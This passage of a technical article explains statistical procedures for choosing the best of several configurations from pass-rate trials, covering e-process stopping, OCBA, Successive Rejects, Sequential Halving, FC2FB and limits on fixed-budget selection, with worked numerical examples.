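The p-value of 0.004 would have been valid if the developer had decided beforehand to run exactly 1,000 tasks on each configuration and look once. If two configurations are equally good, an ordinary 5 percent test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each look, and the overall chance grows with more looks. Ten evenly spaced looks produce at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time, and a hundred looks about 37 percent. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain eventually, because the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, fluctuates slowly but without bound and so crosses any fixed threshold.

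If B is only slightly worse than A, and the developer checks after every task and stops at the first significant difference, the developer is almost as likely to choose B as A. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of flexible stopping as the source of many forms of p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps collecting data until the result looks good.

An anytime-valid test removes the problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the entire run. One way to build such a test is to start with one imaginary dollar and bet against the hypothesis that A is no better than B. In each round, both configurations get one new task. If only A passes, the money grows by a seventh. If only B passes, it shrinks by a seventh, and otherwise it stays the same. When the hypothesis is true, the bet is fair or unfavorable, so the expected amount is at most one dollar no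 matter how the developer decides when to stop. Statisticians call a running amount with this property an e-process.

The money may still grow by luck, but by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/alpha dollars is at most alpha. If a gambler in a fair game had more than a 1 in 60 chance of ever reaching $60, quitting at $60 would return more than the original dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The developer can therefore check the money after every round and declare A better than B when it reaches $60. With a separate bet for every ordered pair of configurations, each of the other three configurations has at most a 1 in 60 chance of ever being declared better than A, which keeps the total error within 5 percent.

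At true rates of 0.80 and 0.75, this bet reaches $60 after about 1,140 rounds. It needs no normal approximation and no d. One seventh is the best stake only for these rates, so in practice the developer has to adjust the stake from the results of earlier rounds, which takes somewhat longer. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bet to decide which of two language models people prefer.

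Track-and-Stop's threshold also comes from a bet of this sort. Park, Hwang and Park (2026), in *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification*, derive it from an e-process that spreads the money over all possible success rates instead of guessing one. After n results from one candidate, betting on the best-fitting rate from the start would have produced at most 2√n times as much money as spreading it. With two candidates the factor is at most 2t, which is the source of the 2t in the threshold. A designer who works with the e-process directly can stop when it reaches (k − 1)/delta and doesn't have to derive a new threshold for each kind of problem. The hard part is then finding an e-process that grows quickly.

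The k − 1 comes from the Bonferroni split again, and it adds few trials to selection because it enters only through a logarithm. Ranking all the candidates is harder, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Badithela and colleagues reduce the number of trials by transferring the error allowance of each settled comparison to those still open. In tests on robot control programs, where every trial takes time on real hardware, their method needed up to 50 percent fewer trials than earlier methods with a guarantee.

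### Ties, endless runs and wasted caution

If A and B both succeed on exactly 80 percent of tasks, a procedure without a d may never stop, because neither is ahead and the procedure is designed to avoid declaring a false lead. With the proven threshold and a delta of 0.05, Track-and-Stop would run forever at least 93 percent of the time. It does stop when A and B are nearly tied, but a gap of 0.001 takes about 2,500 times as long as a gap of 0.05.

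Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when candidates tie for best, the procedure needs a tolerance, as in a good-selection guarantee. In *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, Truong (2025) instead modifies Track-and-Stop's stopping rule to handle several best candidates. For a developer, a tolerance is the more natural solution, because two configurations with the same success rate are equally worth releasing.

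Ties between weaker candidates can keep a procedure from stopping even when the best candidate is well ahead. Suppose that B and C both have a rate of 0.75 and that unlucky early results eliminate A. The procedure is left with two equal candidates and may never finish. The usual high-probability limits on τ don't exclude this, because they don't restrict how long a run can last once it exceeds them. A bound on the average is better but still allows a few extremely long runs. Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing the Loose Brake*, prove that endless runs can occur, and they design procedures for which the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length.

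One way to get such a guarantee is to run many independent copies of a procedure in rotation, wait until about half have stopped, and return the answer with the most votes. Balagopalan and colleagues use this scheme in their work on fixed budgets. The run is then very long only if about half the copies are slow at once. This requires paying for the tests in every copy, so a developer with expensive tests may prefer to cap the run and accept that it gives no certified answer if it reaches the cap.

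Procedures that do stop often stop later than they need to. In the running example, B is the only rival close enough to A to have a real chance of overtaking it, yet the Bonferroni split reserves two thirds of the error allowance for C and D. Kim and Nelson's procedure therefore errs less than 2 percent of the time, and the developer collects more samples than the 5 percent target requires. Kim (2021), in *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion*, compares all the survivors together instead of in pairs, and reports that this significantly outperforms a widely used sequential procedure. The new procedures are heuristics, though, and have not been proven to reach the target probability they aim for.

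A 2014 simulation study, *Ranking and Selection*, compared a later version of Kim and Nelson's procedure with a Bayesian one that stops when the posterior probability of correct selection is high enough. The Kim and Nelson version often failed to finish within 120,000 trials. Even with d ten times larger, it needed many more samples than the Bayesian procedure. Some of those extra samples were necessary for the fixed-confidence guarantee, which the Bayesian procedure lacks.

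## How fixed-budget procedures divide their samples

A developer who can pay for only 4,000 tasks has to decide how many each configuration gets. Equal sampling gives 1,000 to each of the four. B then finishes ahead of A in about 0.37 percent of experiments, and C does so in about one in ten million. Half of the budget goes to C and D, although neither has a realistic chance of winning.

Two families of procedures are designed to use those tasks better. Allocation procedures estimate how hard each candidate is to distinguish from the best and give more samples to the hard ones. Elimination procedures test every candidate equally, drop the weakest and repeat with the rest.

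### The error exponent

Suppose the developer fixes the shares in advance, so that candidate i gets a share wᵢ of the budget and the best candidate gets w_b. Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, proved that for most common kinds of result the error probability e(T) then falls exponentially:

(1/T) × ln(1/e(T)) → G as T grows.

The number G is the error exponent. An inferior candidate i can win only if its average catches up with the best candidate's average, which means that the two averages meet at some value x between the true means. The rate function I(x) measures how unlikely it is, per sample, for a candidate's average to end up near x. The exponent for candidate i is then

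Gᵢ = min over x of [w_b I_b(x) + wᵢ Iᵢ(x)],

where the minimum finds the meeting point that chance reaches most easily. The overall exponent G is the smallest of the Gᵢ, because with a large enough budget the rival with the smallest Gᵢ causes nearly all the errors. For normal results with variances σ² and a gap of Δᵢ, the formula becomes

Gᵢ = Δᵢ² / (2 (σ_b²/w_b + σᵢ²/wᵢ)).

The developer can use the normal formula for binary scores, as with Bechhofer's design, but with each configuration's own variance. Under equal sampling, the formula gives about 0.0009 for B, 0.0034 for C and 0.0125 for D, so G is 0.0009.

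The exponent describes how fast the error shrinks, but not how large it is. exp(−TG) is 2.7 percent at 4,000 tasks, about seven times the true error of 0.37 percent. Glynn and Juneja show that (k − 1) × exp(−TG) is an upper bound on the error at every budget, and that bound is 8.2 percent at 4,000 tasks.

### The best fixed shares

The optimal static allocation is the set of shares that makes G as large as possible. For normal results it satisfies two conditions:

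Δᵢ² / (σ_b²/w_b + σᵢ²/wᵢ) is the same for every inferior candidate, and

(w_b/σ_b)² = Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ)², summed over the inferior candidates.

Under the first condition, every rival has roughly the same chance of overtaking the best. If C had a much smaller chance than B, the developer could reduce the total error by moving tasks from C to B. The second condition sets the best candidate's share, which has to be large because its average is compared with every rival's.

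For the four configurations, the shares are about 43.6 percent for A, 46.6 for B, 7.8 for C and 2.0 for D. The exponent rises from 0.0009 under equal sampling to 0.0016, so in the long run the developer needs a little over half as many tasks to reach the same error.

Optimizing the shares helps much less when there are only two candidates. The best shares are then proportional to the standard deviations, which are 0.40 for A and 0.43 for B, so equal sampling is almost optimal. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, note that for two normal candidates the exponent under equal sampling is at least half the best exponent.

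The normal formula can divide samples poorly when success rates are close to 0 or 1. One of Glynn and Juneja's examples is equivalent to a best candidate with a success rate of 0.08 and two rivals at 0.01. The best candidate should get 49 percent of the samples, but the normal formula gives it 66 percent. Averaging the scores in batches to make them more nearly normal doesn't help, because batching multiplies every rate function by the same number and so doesn't change the optimal shares.

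### Optimal computing budget allocation

The most widely used allocation procedure is older than this theory. Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published optimal computing budget allocation, or OCBA, in 2000, and it now has many variants, including one for pairwise comparisons. OCBA sets the numbers of samples N in the ratios

Nᵢ / Nⱼ = (σᵢ²/Δᵢ²) / (σⱼ²/Δⱼ²) for inferior candidates i and j, and

N_b = σ_b × √( Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ² ) for the best.

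An inferior candidate thus gets more samples if its results are noisy, and four times as many if its gap is half as large. Glynn and Juneja show that these ratios follow from the optimal conditions when the best candidate gets far more samples than any rival. Here B needs slightly more tasks than A, so that condition fails, but the shares are still fairly close to optimal: 41.3 percent for A, 43.1 for B, 12.1 for C and 3.5 for D.

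OCBA estimates the gaps and variances as it runs. It first tests every candidate a few times, commonly between 5 and 20, and calculates the shares from the observed averages and variances. It then releases a little more of the budget, tests the candidates that are below their shares, recalculates, and repeats until it has used all T samples.

A static oracle, an imaginary sampler that sets its shares in advance from the true distributions, allows the two sets of shares to be compared without estimation error. (For binary scores, no real procedure can match the oracle on every problem.) At 4,000 tasks, the OCBA shares lead to a wrong choice about 0.025 percent of the time and the shares with the best exponent about 0.05 percent. The shares with the best exponent do worse because they give B, C and D the same chance of overtaking A, which makes the total error about three times the chance for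 any one of them. By the normal approximation, the better exponent makes up for this only at about 10,000 tasks, when both error probabilities are near one in 80 million.

Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024), in *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation*, point out that the exponent does not reflect the number of inferior candidates or the size of the budget. They derive a more precise approximation that depends on both, and report better results from it on small test problems.

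They also discuss very small budgets, where additional samples can even lower the probability of correct selection. If each configuration gets one task and the developer breaks ties at random, the developer picks A about 29 percent of the time. If A alone then gets another hundred tasks, its pass rate settles near 0.80, while any rival that passed its single task still has a pass rate of 1.00. The developer now picks A only if B, C and D all failed, which happens 3 percent of the time.

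### Successive Rejects

Elimination procedures don't need to estimate gaps or variances. Audibert and colleagues proposed Successive Rejects, which divides the budget into k − 1 phases and drops one candidate at the end of each. By the end of phase j, every surviving candidate has had

nⱼ = (T − k) / (L × (k + 1 − j)) samples, rounded up,

where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. Dividing by L keeps the total within T. At the end of each phase the procedure compares the survivors' averages over all their samples so far and drops the lowest.

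With four candidates, L is 1.583. If the developer has 4,000 tasks, the procedure runs every configuration on 631 in the first phase and drops the worst, usually D. It then brings the remaining three up to 842 tasks each and usually drops C. A and B continue to 1,262 tasks each, and the procedure selects the one with the higher pass rate.

Audibert and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by

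H2 = max over i of i / Δ₍ᵢ₎²,

where Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the gap of the candidate ranked i-th. A candidate with a small gap makes the problem hard, and so does a large number of candidates within a moderate gap. In the example, the values are 2/0.05² = 800 for B, 3/0.10² = 300 for C and 4/0.20² = 100 for D. The best candidate counts as having the same gap as the runner-up, which gives 400. H2 is therefore 800, and B alone determines it.

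Their bound on the error probability is

e(T) ≤ (k(k − 1)/2) × exp(−(T − k)/(L × H2)).

At 4,000 tasks this is 6 × exp(−3.15), or about 0.26.

### Sequential Halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced Sequential Halving, which drops candidates faster than Successive Rejects. It runs log₂k rounds, rounded up, and gives each round the same share of the budget. In each round it divides the samples equally among the remaining candidates, then keeps the better half. Like Successive Rejects, it has no parameters to tune.

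Four configurations require two rounds of 2,000 tasks each. Each configuration gets 500 tasks in the first round, and the two survivors, usually A and B, get 1,000 more each in the second. If the developer chooses between the survivors using only the second-round results, the probability of a wrong choice is about 0.4 percent under a normal approximation. That is no better than equal sampling, which also compares A and B on 1,000 tasks each. Including the first-round results increases the comparison to 1,500 tasks each and reduces the probability of a wrong choice to about 0.06 percent.

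| Division of 4,000 tasks | A | B | C | D | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Sequential Halving, new results only | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 0.4% |
| Successive Rejects | 1,262 | 1,262 | 842 | 631 | 0.13% |
| Sequential Halving, all results | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 0.06% |
| Shares with the best exponent, rates known | 1,745 | 1,865 | 310 | 80 | 0.05% |
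| OCBA shares, rates known | 1,653 | 1,726 | 483 | 138 | 0.025% |

These are approximate figures for the usual course of events, in which the elimination procedures drop C and D first.

Elimination saves many more samples when there are many candidates. With 100 configurations and 20,000 tasks, equal sampling tests each configuration on 200 tasks. Successive Rejects drops the first configuration after testing each on 43 tasks, and it tests the last two on about 2,120 tasks each. Sequential Halving drops 50 configurations after 28 tasks each, and its last two get about 1,430 tasks each in the final round alone.

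### What the published bounds can show

Successive Rejects has an error of about 0.13 percent in this example, a third of the 0.4 percent for Sequential Halving with new results only. The 26 percent bound for Successive Rejects is not comparable with that 0.4 percent, because the bound must hold for every problem with four candidates, scores between 0 and 1 and an H2 of 800, whereas the 0.4 percent is an estimate for one problem whose success rates are known.

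The factor of 200 between 26 percent and 0.13 percent comes from steps in the proof. Audibert and colleagues add up six ways the procedure might lose the best candidate and treat each as if it were as likely as the most likely one. In the example, only the chance that B overtakes A in the last phase matters, and counting that alone would give 4.3 percent. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the greatest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have. With the true variances, the same kind of exponential bound comes to 1.1 percent. The rest of the gap arises because such a bound always overstates the tail of a normal distribution.

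Even a developer who knew the gaps and chose a budget from the published bound would run about 6,070 tasks to get an error of 5 percent, although about 1,200 are enough for these success rates.

Bounds like this one are more useful for showing how the necessary budget grows as problems get harder. In *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) prove that no procedure can keep its error below the order of exp(−T/(H ln k)) on all problems, where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior candidates. Successive Rejects is therefore optimal in the worst case, apart from constants. But the exponent in their theorem contains a factor of 400, so at 4,000 tasks the theorem doesn't rule out a procedure far better than any in the table. Adapting to an unknown H is also hardest when many candidates are close to the best, whereas in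 the example only B is close.

### How an unlucky start can freeze a candidate

The OCBA shares gave the lowest error in the table, but only because the calculation used the true success rates. Glynn and Juneja warned in 2004 that estimation errors could make an adaptive procedure considerably worse, especially if the candidate leading at some stage isn't the best one. Track-and-Stop takes extra samples of under-sampled candidates for this reason, but OCBA does not.

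Wu and Zhou proved that this risk spoils OCBA's long-run performance. If the initial sample is a constant n0 for each candidate, whatever the total budget, then for normal results the error probability is at least

C / T^((k − 1)(n0 − 1))

for some constant C. It falls polynomially instead of exponentially, even though OCBA's shares do converge to their intended values.

The proof constructs a bad start in which an inferior candidate leads and each other candidate's initial results happen to be very close together. OCBA then estimates a low variance for those other candidates and treats their means as already well estimated. If their estimated standard deviations are as low as about 1/T, OCBA never samples them again and selects the inferior leader. With normally distributed results, the chance of such a start shrinks only as a power of T. For four candidates with n0 = 10 initial samples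 each, the power is 27, so the lower bound on the error probability is already tiny at modest budgets, but with n0 = 2 the power is only 3.

Binary scores make the freezing much worse, because ten of them can easily be identical. Suppose the developer runs OCBA with ten initial tasks per configuration, and B passes all ten while the others each fail at least one. B's estimated variance is zero, so its share of the remaining tasks is also zero. B therefore keeps its perfect record and wins regardless of the budget. This happens in nearly 5 percent of experiments, or nearly 8 percent counting similar starts by C and D. The developer can prevent a zero share by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each configuration's results when estimating its variance.

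### Why tracking the optimal shares is not enough

Li and Wan prove that this difficulty extends beyond OCBA. A procedure is consistent if its probability of correct selection approaches 1 on every problem as the budget grows. For normal results with unknown variances, every consistent procedure whose sample shares approach the optimal static allocation on every problem has an error exponent of zero, regardless of the number of candidates or the selection rule. The same is true for binary scores.

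Their argument compares the real problem with an imaginary one, as the lower bound for fixed-confidence procedures does. Suppose that in the real problem A is the best of several candidates with normally distributed results. In the imaginary problem B is the best, and its results have a standard deviation s close to zero. A few samples are enough to find B's mean, so the optimal allocation gives B a share of the samples roughly proportional to s. A consistent procedure that tracks this allocation must pick B on the basis of those few samples. In the real problem, B may produce similar results by chance, and the procedure then wrongly picks B.

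The error exponent in the real problem can't exceed the information per unit of budget that the procedure would collect to tell the two problems apart. Each sample from B contributes information that grows like ln(1/s), so the total is roughly proportional to s × ln(1/s). That product approaches zero as s shrinks, falling from 0.046 when s is 0.01 to 0.0009 when s is 0.0001. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the exponent must be zero.

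With binary scores, the same thing can happen when a candidate appears to fail almost everything. Suppose a procedure tests every configuration at least √T times and otherwise follows the estimated optimal shares. If A fails all of its √T tasks, its estimated share is zero and stays zero. This happens with probability 0.2^√T, which eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in T. But at 4,000 tasks it is already about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a zero exponent alone is no reason to expect frequent errors at ordinary budgets.

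The result does not hold in some settings. If the variances of normal candidates are known and no two means are equal, a procedure can track the optimal shares and keep exponential decay. A tie between two inferior candidates brings the exponent back to zero, even though it does not affect which candidate is best.

### Reserving part of the budget for equal sampling

To remedy this, both pairs of researchers recommend spending a fixed fraction of the budget on equal sampling. A bad start must then last for a number of samples proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Wu and Zhou prove exponential decay for OCBA when the initial sample grows in proportion to the budget.

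They also tested the change on six problems with normally distributed results and budgets from 200 to 4,000. Reserving a fifth of the budget for initial samples gave a higher probability of correct selection than an initial sample of 10 per candidate at every budget they tried. On two of the problems, the original OCBA needed about three times the budget of one modified version to reach a 95 percent probability. In both, the best candidate's results were four or five times as noisy as its rivals', so ten results gave a poor estimate of its mean. Small initial samples can therefore make selection less reliable at ordinary budgets too.

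Li and Wan show that the mixture can do better in the long run than equal sampling alone. If a small fraction λ of the budget goes to tracking and the rest to equal sampling, the exponent for binary scores is

(1 + (k/2 − 1)λ) × the exponent under equal sampling.

The factor k/2 comes from the most likely way to err, in which the best candidate and its strongest rival look almost equally good. In that case, tracking gives each of the two about half of its samples, while equal sampling gives each only 1/k. With four configurations, moving 5 percent of the budget to tracking raises the exponent by 5 percent. The formula holds only when λ is small enough, and how small depends on the unknown success rates.

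In practice, a developer might reserve half the budget for equal sampling. With 4,000 tasks, each configuration first gets 500. C and D then already have more than their OCBA shares, so nearly all of the remaining 2,000 tasks go to A and B, which finish with about 1,500 each. Sequential Halving divides the tasks the same way. Both Sequential Halving and Successive Rejects guarantee every candidate a fixed fraction of the budget before the first elimination, so their error probabilities fall exponentially as the budget grows, without any special precaution.

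Li and Wan also reserved half of the budget in a simulation with three normal candidates. At 2,400 samples, the estimated exponents were about 0.21 for the mixed procedures, 0.17 for equal sampling and 0.22 for the static oracle. Without the reserve, they had fallen close to zero. At that budget, an exponent of 0.17 means an error probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, so the mixed procedures' advantage over equal sampling has no practical value. Li and Wan acknowledge that their theory is asymptotic and that procedures aiming at the optimal shares have often performed well at finite budgets. Similarly, Wu and Zhou note that equal sampling must eventually overtake the version of OCBA with a constant initial sample, but perhaps only at budgets where the error is already close to zero.

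## Whether one kind of procedure can do the other's job

A developer with a fixed-confidence procedure and only 8,000 tasks could choose a delta, start the procedure and stop it when the tasks run out. How well this works depends partly on whether a fixed budget makes selection harder.

### Which setting is harder

Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two settings for two candidates. For fixed confidence, they divide the expected number of samples by ln(1/delta). For a fixed budget, they divide T by ln(1/e(T)). Both ratios give the number of samples that it takes to shrink a very small error by a further factor of about 2.7. For normal results with known standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a gap of Δ, the best achievable value is the same in both settings:

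2(σ₁ + σ₂)² / Δ².

Stopping early therefore saves no samples in the limit. Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 does save samples, needing on average only a quarter as many as a test of fixed size, but it assumes both means are known and only has to decide which mean belongs to which candidate. When the means are unknown, a fixed-confidence procedure must also rule out the possibility that the other candidate is slightly better. This takes four times as many samples, which cancels the saving.

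For binary scores, the fixed budget is the easier setting, though often by very little. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the best values are about 557 tasks for fixed confidence and 556 for a fixed budget. With rates of 0.99 and 0.90, they are about 44 and 39. The values differ because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. A fixed-confidence procedure usually gets typical results and needs enough of them to rule out other, imaginary problems, so the number of tasks it needs depends on kl(real rate, imaginary rate). A fixed-budget procedure goes wrong when the real problem happens to produce results typical of an imaginary one, so its chance of error depends on kl(imaginary rate, real rate). The fixed-budget values assume sampling shares that suit the two success rates, and the developer doesn't know those rates.

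The fixed budget can be the harder setting when there are many candidates. H is again the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior candidates. When delta is small, a fixed-confidence procedure needs on the order of H ln(1/delta) samples, even if the user doesn't know H. Carpentier and Locatelli show that, unless the user knows a good upper limit on H beforehand, a fixed-budget procedure needs about ln k times as many samples on some problems to reach the same error. For 100 candidates, ln k is 4.6.

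A similar construction in Degenne (2023), *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, shows where the extra factor comes from. It starts with a leader and the other candidates evenly spaced below it. Each of k − 1 new problems then moves a different candidate as far above the leader as it was below. In a new problem, a procedure errs if the raised candidate's results happen to look as poor as they did before. To make this unlikely enough, the procedure has to keep testing a candidate that looks poor. The candidate in place i needs a share of the budget proportional to 1/i, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k grows like ln k. With enough candidates, the necessary shares exceed the whole budget, so the procedure cannot make errors unlikely enough on every problem, whereas a fixed-confidence procedure could keep sampling.

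Carpentier and Locatelli state their theorem for every procedure, but Degenne reads it as covering only those that select the option with the highest average over all samples, which would exclude Successive Rejects. Degenne proves a version without that restriction for normally distributed results.

### Cutting off a fixed-confidence run

Despite this extra factor, Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a fixed budget is never harder than fixed confidence by more than logarithmic factors. Their argument starts with a fixed-confidence procedure that, for every delta, takes more than

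a ln(1/delta) + c

samples with probability at most delta. The constants a and c depend on the problem but not on delta.

If the developer knew a and c, one run would be enough. The developer would choose the delta for which this expression equals T, end the run after T samples, and name an arbitrary candidate if the procedure had not stopped by then. The probability of choosing wrongly would be at most 2 delta, because the procedure stops with a wrong answer with probability at most delta and fails to stop in time with probability at most delta.

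In practice a and c depend on the unknown gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues' algorithm, FC2FB (for "fixed confidence to fixed budget"), gets around this by trying many values of delta, the strictest first. It divides the budget equally among R stages, where R is log₂(T/Q) rounded down and Q is roughly the smallest number of samples with which the procedure can do anything useful. For ordinary selection they suggest setting Q to the number of candidates. Stage r starts the procedure afresh with

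delta = exp(−2^(R − r))

and cuts it off when the stage's samples run out. FC2FB returns the answer of the first stage that stops by itself. If none does, it returns an arbitrary candidate.

With 8,000 samples and a Q of 4, there are ten stages of 800 samples each. Suppose that a is 100 and c is 0, and that FC2FB isn't given either value.

| Stage | Delta | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e⁻⁵¹² | 51,200 |
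| 5 | e⁻³² | 3,200 |
| 6 | e⁻¹⁶ | 1,600 |
| 7 | e⁻⁸, or 0.03% | 800 |
| 8 | e⁻⁴, or 1.8% | 400 |
| 9 | e⁻², or 14% | 200 |
| 10 | e⁻¹, or 37% | 100 |

The first six stages will probably run out of samples, which wastes 4,800 samples but does no other harm. Stage 7 is the first with enough samples to stop. FC2FB can err only if stage 7 fails to stop or if one of the first seven stages stops with a wrong answer. Each event has a probability of at most about 0.03 percent, since the stricter stages add almost nothing, so the total error probability is at most about 0.07 percent.

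A developer who knew that a was 100 could get the same 0.07 percent from a single run of 800 samples. Not knowing it multiplies the cost by ten, the number of stages, and this is the logarithmic factor. Spending all 8,000 samples on one run would bring the bound down to 2e⁻⁸⁰. The published bound for FC2FB is weaker still, because the proof simplifies several steps:

e(T) ≤ 3 exp(−T / (4Q + 4a log₂(T/Q))).

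In this example it comes to 49 percent.

The four configurations with success rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60 are a much harder problem. With its proven threshold, Track-and-Stop would need about 7,100 tasks on average even at the 37 percent delta of stage 10, and each stage has only 800. Nearly every run of FC2FB would end without an answer, and its arbitrary choice would be right one time in four. If the developer instead ran 2,000 tasks on each configuration and picked the highest pass rate, the choice would be wrong about once in 13,000 experiments. (Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover Track-and-Stop anyway, because the known limits on its sample size hold only as delta approaches zero.)

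A developer could improve on this by choosing the configuration that leads over all 8,000 results instead of an arbitrary one. FC2FB discards the results of earlier stages, and Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less practical for small problems.

FC2FB was tested in simulations with 32 candidates whose results were normally distributed. The runner-up's mean was 0.1 below the best, and all the others were 0.8 below it. Using an elimination procedure that was given each candidate's noise level, FC2FB picked the wrong candidate less often than both Sequential Halving and a version of it adapted to unequal noise, at every budget except 1,000. The method's main use so far is in theory, where it turns a good fixed-confidence bound into a fixed-budget one. For candidates with known, unequal noise, for example, an earlier fixed-budget bound was calculated as if every candidate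 were as close to the best as the runner-up, while the bound from FC2FB uses each candidate's own gap.

### Following the best fixed-confidence shares

A developer might think of a simpler conversion: keep the sampling rule of an optimal fixed-confidence procedure, drop its stopping rule, and select the leader after T samples. Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification*, show that this can do arbitrarily badly. Their example has three candidates with binary scores and a small number ε:

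| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 − ε |
| Second problem | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 − ε |

In the first problem, candidate 1 is the best by a wide margin of 0.1. In the second, candidate 2 is the best, and nearly all the difficulty is in telling it apart from candidate 3. The optimal fixed-confidence allocation for the second problem therefore gives candidate 1 a share of the tests proportional to ε². When ε is 0.01, that share is about 0.25 percent, or 20 tests out of 8,000.

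Suppose the first problem is the real one, but candidate 1 starts badly and its pass rate looks like 0.4. The procedure then follows the shares for the second problem and hardly tests candidate 1 again. A candidate with a true rate of 0.6 passes eight or fewer of 20 tests about 6 percent of the time. If the procedure gave candidate 1 only 20 tests and this happened, it would select candidate 2. Equal sampling with the same 8,000 tests would make a mistake on this problem less than once in a trillion experiments. As ε shrinks, so does the number of tests that could correct a bad start, and the error exponent on the first problem approaches zero even though that problem gets no harder. Forced exploration doesn't help, because the number of forced tests in Track-and-Stop grows only with the square root of the total.

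This doesn't contradict the theorem about FC2FB, which keeps the stopping rule. After the same bad start, a fixed-confidence procedure with a strict delta can't name candidate 2 until it has also distinguished candidate 2 from candidate 3, which takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The stage will probably use up its samples first, and the next stage begins with fresh results. If the procedure does stop, its guarantee limits the chance of a wrong answer to delta, on the first problem as on any other. Balagopalan and colleagues also require the probability of a long run to be at most delta, so a procedure that gets stuck on the first problem more often than that doesn't qualify, however few samples it needs on average.

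The two results also use different standards. The log₂(T/Q) in FC2FB's bound grows with the budget, so the error exponent it guarantees is zero. Balagopalan and colleagues accept that loss and leave open how large an exponent a fixed-budget procedure can achieve.

### Whether selection has a complexity

In this literature, a selection problem has a complexity if a single formula gives the best achievable performance for every set of true means and a single procedure achieves it for all of them. In the limit of small delta, fixed-confidence selection has a complexity, T*(μ), and Track-and-Stop achieves it for every set of means. Komiyama and colleagues point out that there is therefore no trade-off between problems, since doing worse than T* on one problem doesn't allow a procedure to do better than T* on another.

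A fixed budget is different from fixed confidence. If a procedure uses only √T samples to find out which problem it faces, it gets misleading results too often, for the same reason that a small initial sample spoils OCBA. It has to use a fixed fraction of the budget for this step, and a fraction that suits one problem wastes samples on another.

Qin (2022) asked in *Open Problem* whether fixed-budget selection has a complexity at all, and discussed two natural guesses for the formula, the fixed-confidence complexity and the static oracle's rate (the error exponent under the best fixed shares). Both are correct for two normal candidates with known variances, because the best shares there depend only on the variances and a real procedure can use them. Earlier work with many binary candidates had already shown that neither is correct in general.

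Degenne showed that any complexity must be at least as good as the static oracle's rate on every problem, because for each problem some procedure with fixed shares has the right ones. Degenne also proved that no adaptive procedure can beat the static oracle on every problem. So if a complexity exists, it must be the static oracle's rate, and a single procedure would have to match that rate on every problem.

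Degenne proved that, for two candidates with binary scores, no single fixed-budget procedure makes the probability of error fall as fast as possible on every problem. The proof uses success rates of about a billionth or less. For normally distributed results with a variance of 1, the proof needs at least e^(80/3) candidates, or about 380 billion. Degenne conjectured that the same result holds for small numbers of candidates above two.

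Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved it for three or more candidates. The result covers binary scores, normal results with a known variance, and other families in which the mean determines the whole distribution. For every consistent procedure, there is a problem on which its error exponent is at most

1 / (1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))²), with j running from 3 to k,

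times the static oracle's. This fraction is about 85 percent for three candidates, 77 percent for four, 55 percent for ten and 29 percent for a hundred. Li and Wan's zero exponents concern only procedures whose shares approach the oracle's, whereas this limit applies however the procedure samples.

The 77 percent comes from the same kind of overcommitted budget as Carpentier and Locatelli's extra factor. Goldberger starts with four normal candidates whose means are 0, −1, −L³ and −L⁴, where L is very large. Three other problems change the winner. In one, the top two candidates swap places and move far apart. In another, the third candidate rises far above the rest, and in the last, the fourth does. If the results look like those of the starting problem, a procedure would have to spend almost 100 percent of its budget on the top two candidates, 17.2 percent on the third and 13.4 percent on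 the fourth to match the static oracle on all three other problems. That adds up to 130.6 percent. Scaling every share down to fit gives the procedure 1/1.306, or 76.6 percent, of the oracle's exponent on each problem, and any other division does worse on at least one.

The problem that defeats one procedure may be easy for another, and the proof uses extreme cases, so a developer with four particular configurations should not expect to lose 23 percent of the static oracle's exponent. For binary scores, Goldberger shrinks the same pattern of means until the success rates are nearly equal, and telling such candidates apart would take a very large budget. The theorem gives 77 percent as an upper limit on what a procedure can guarantee for four candidates, and that limit may not be achievable. Degenne shows that equal sampling always reaches at least 1/k of the oracle's exponent, so the best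 guarantee for four candidates is between 25 and 77 percent.

Without a complexity, researchers need another standard. Komiyama and colleagues fix a measure of difficulty, such as H, and look for the procedure with the best worst-case exponent relative to it. They found one that comes as close as desired to the optimum, but computing its sampling shares is almost infeasible. A simpler version, which uses a neural network to choose the shares, did at least as well as equal sampling and Successive Rejects on three test problems with three candidates and 2,000 samples.

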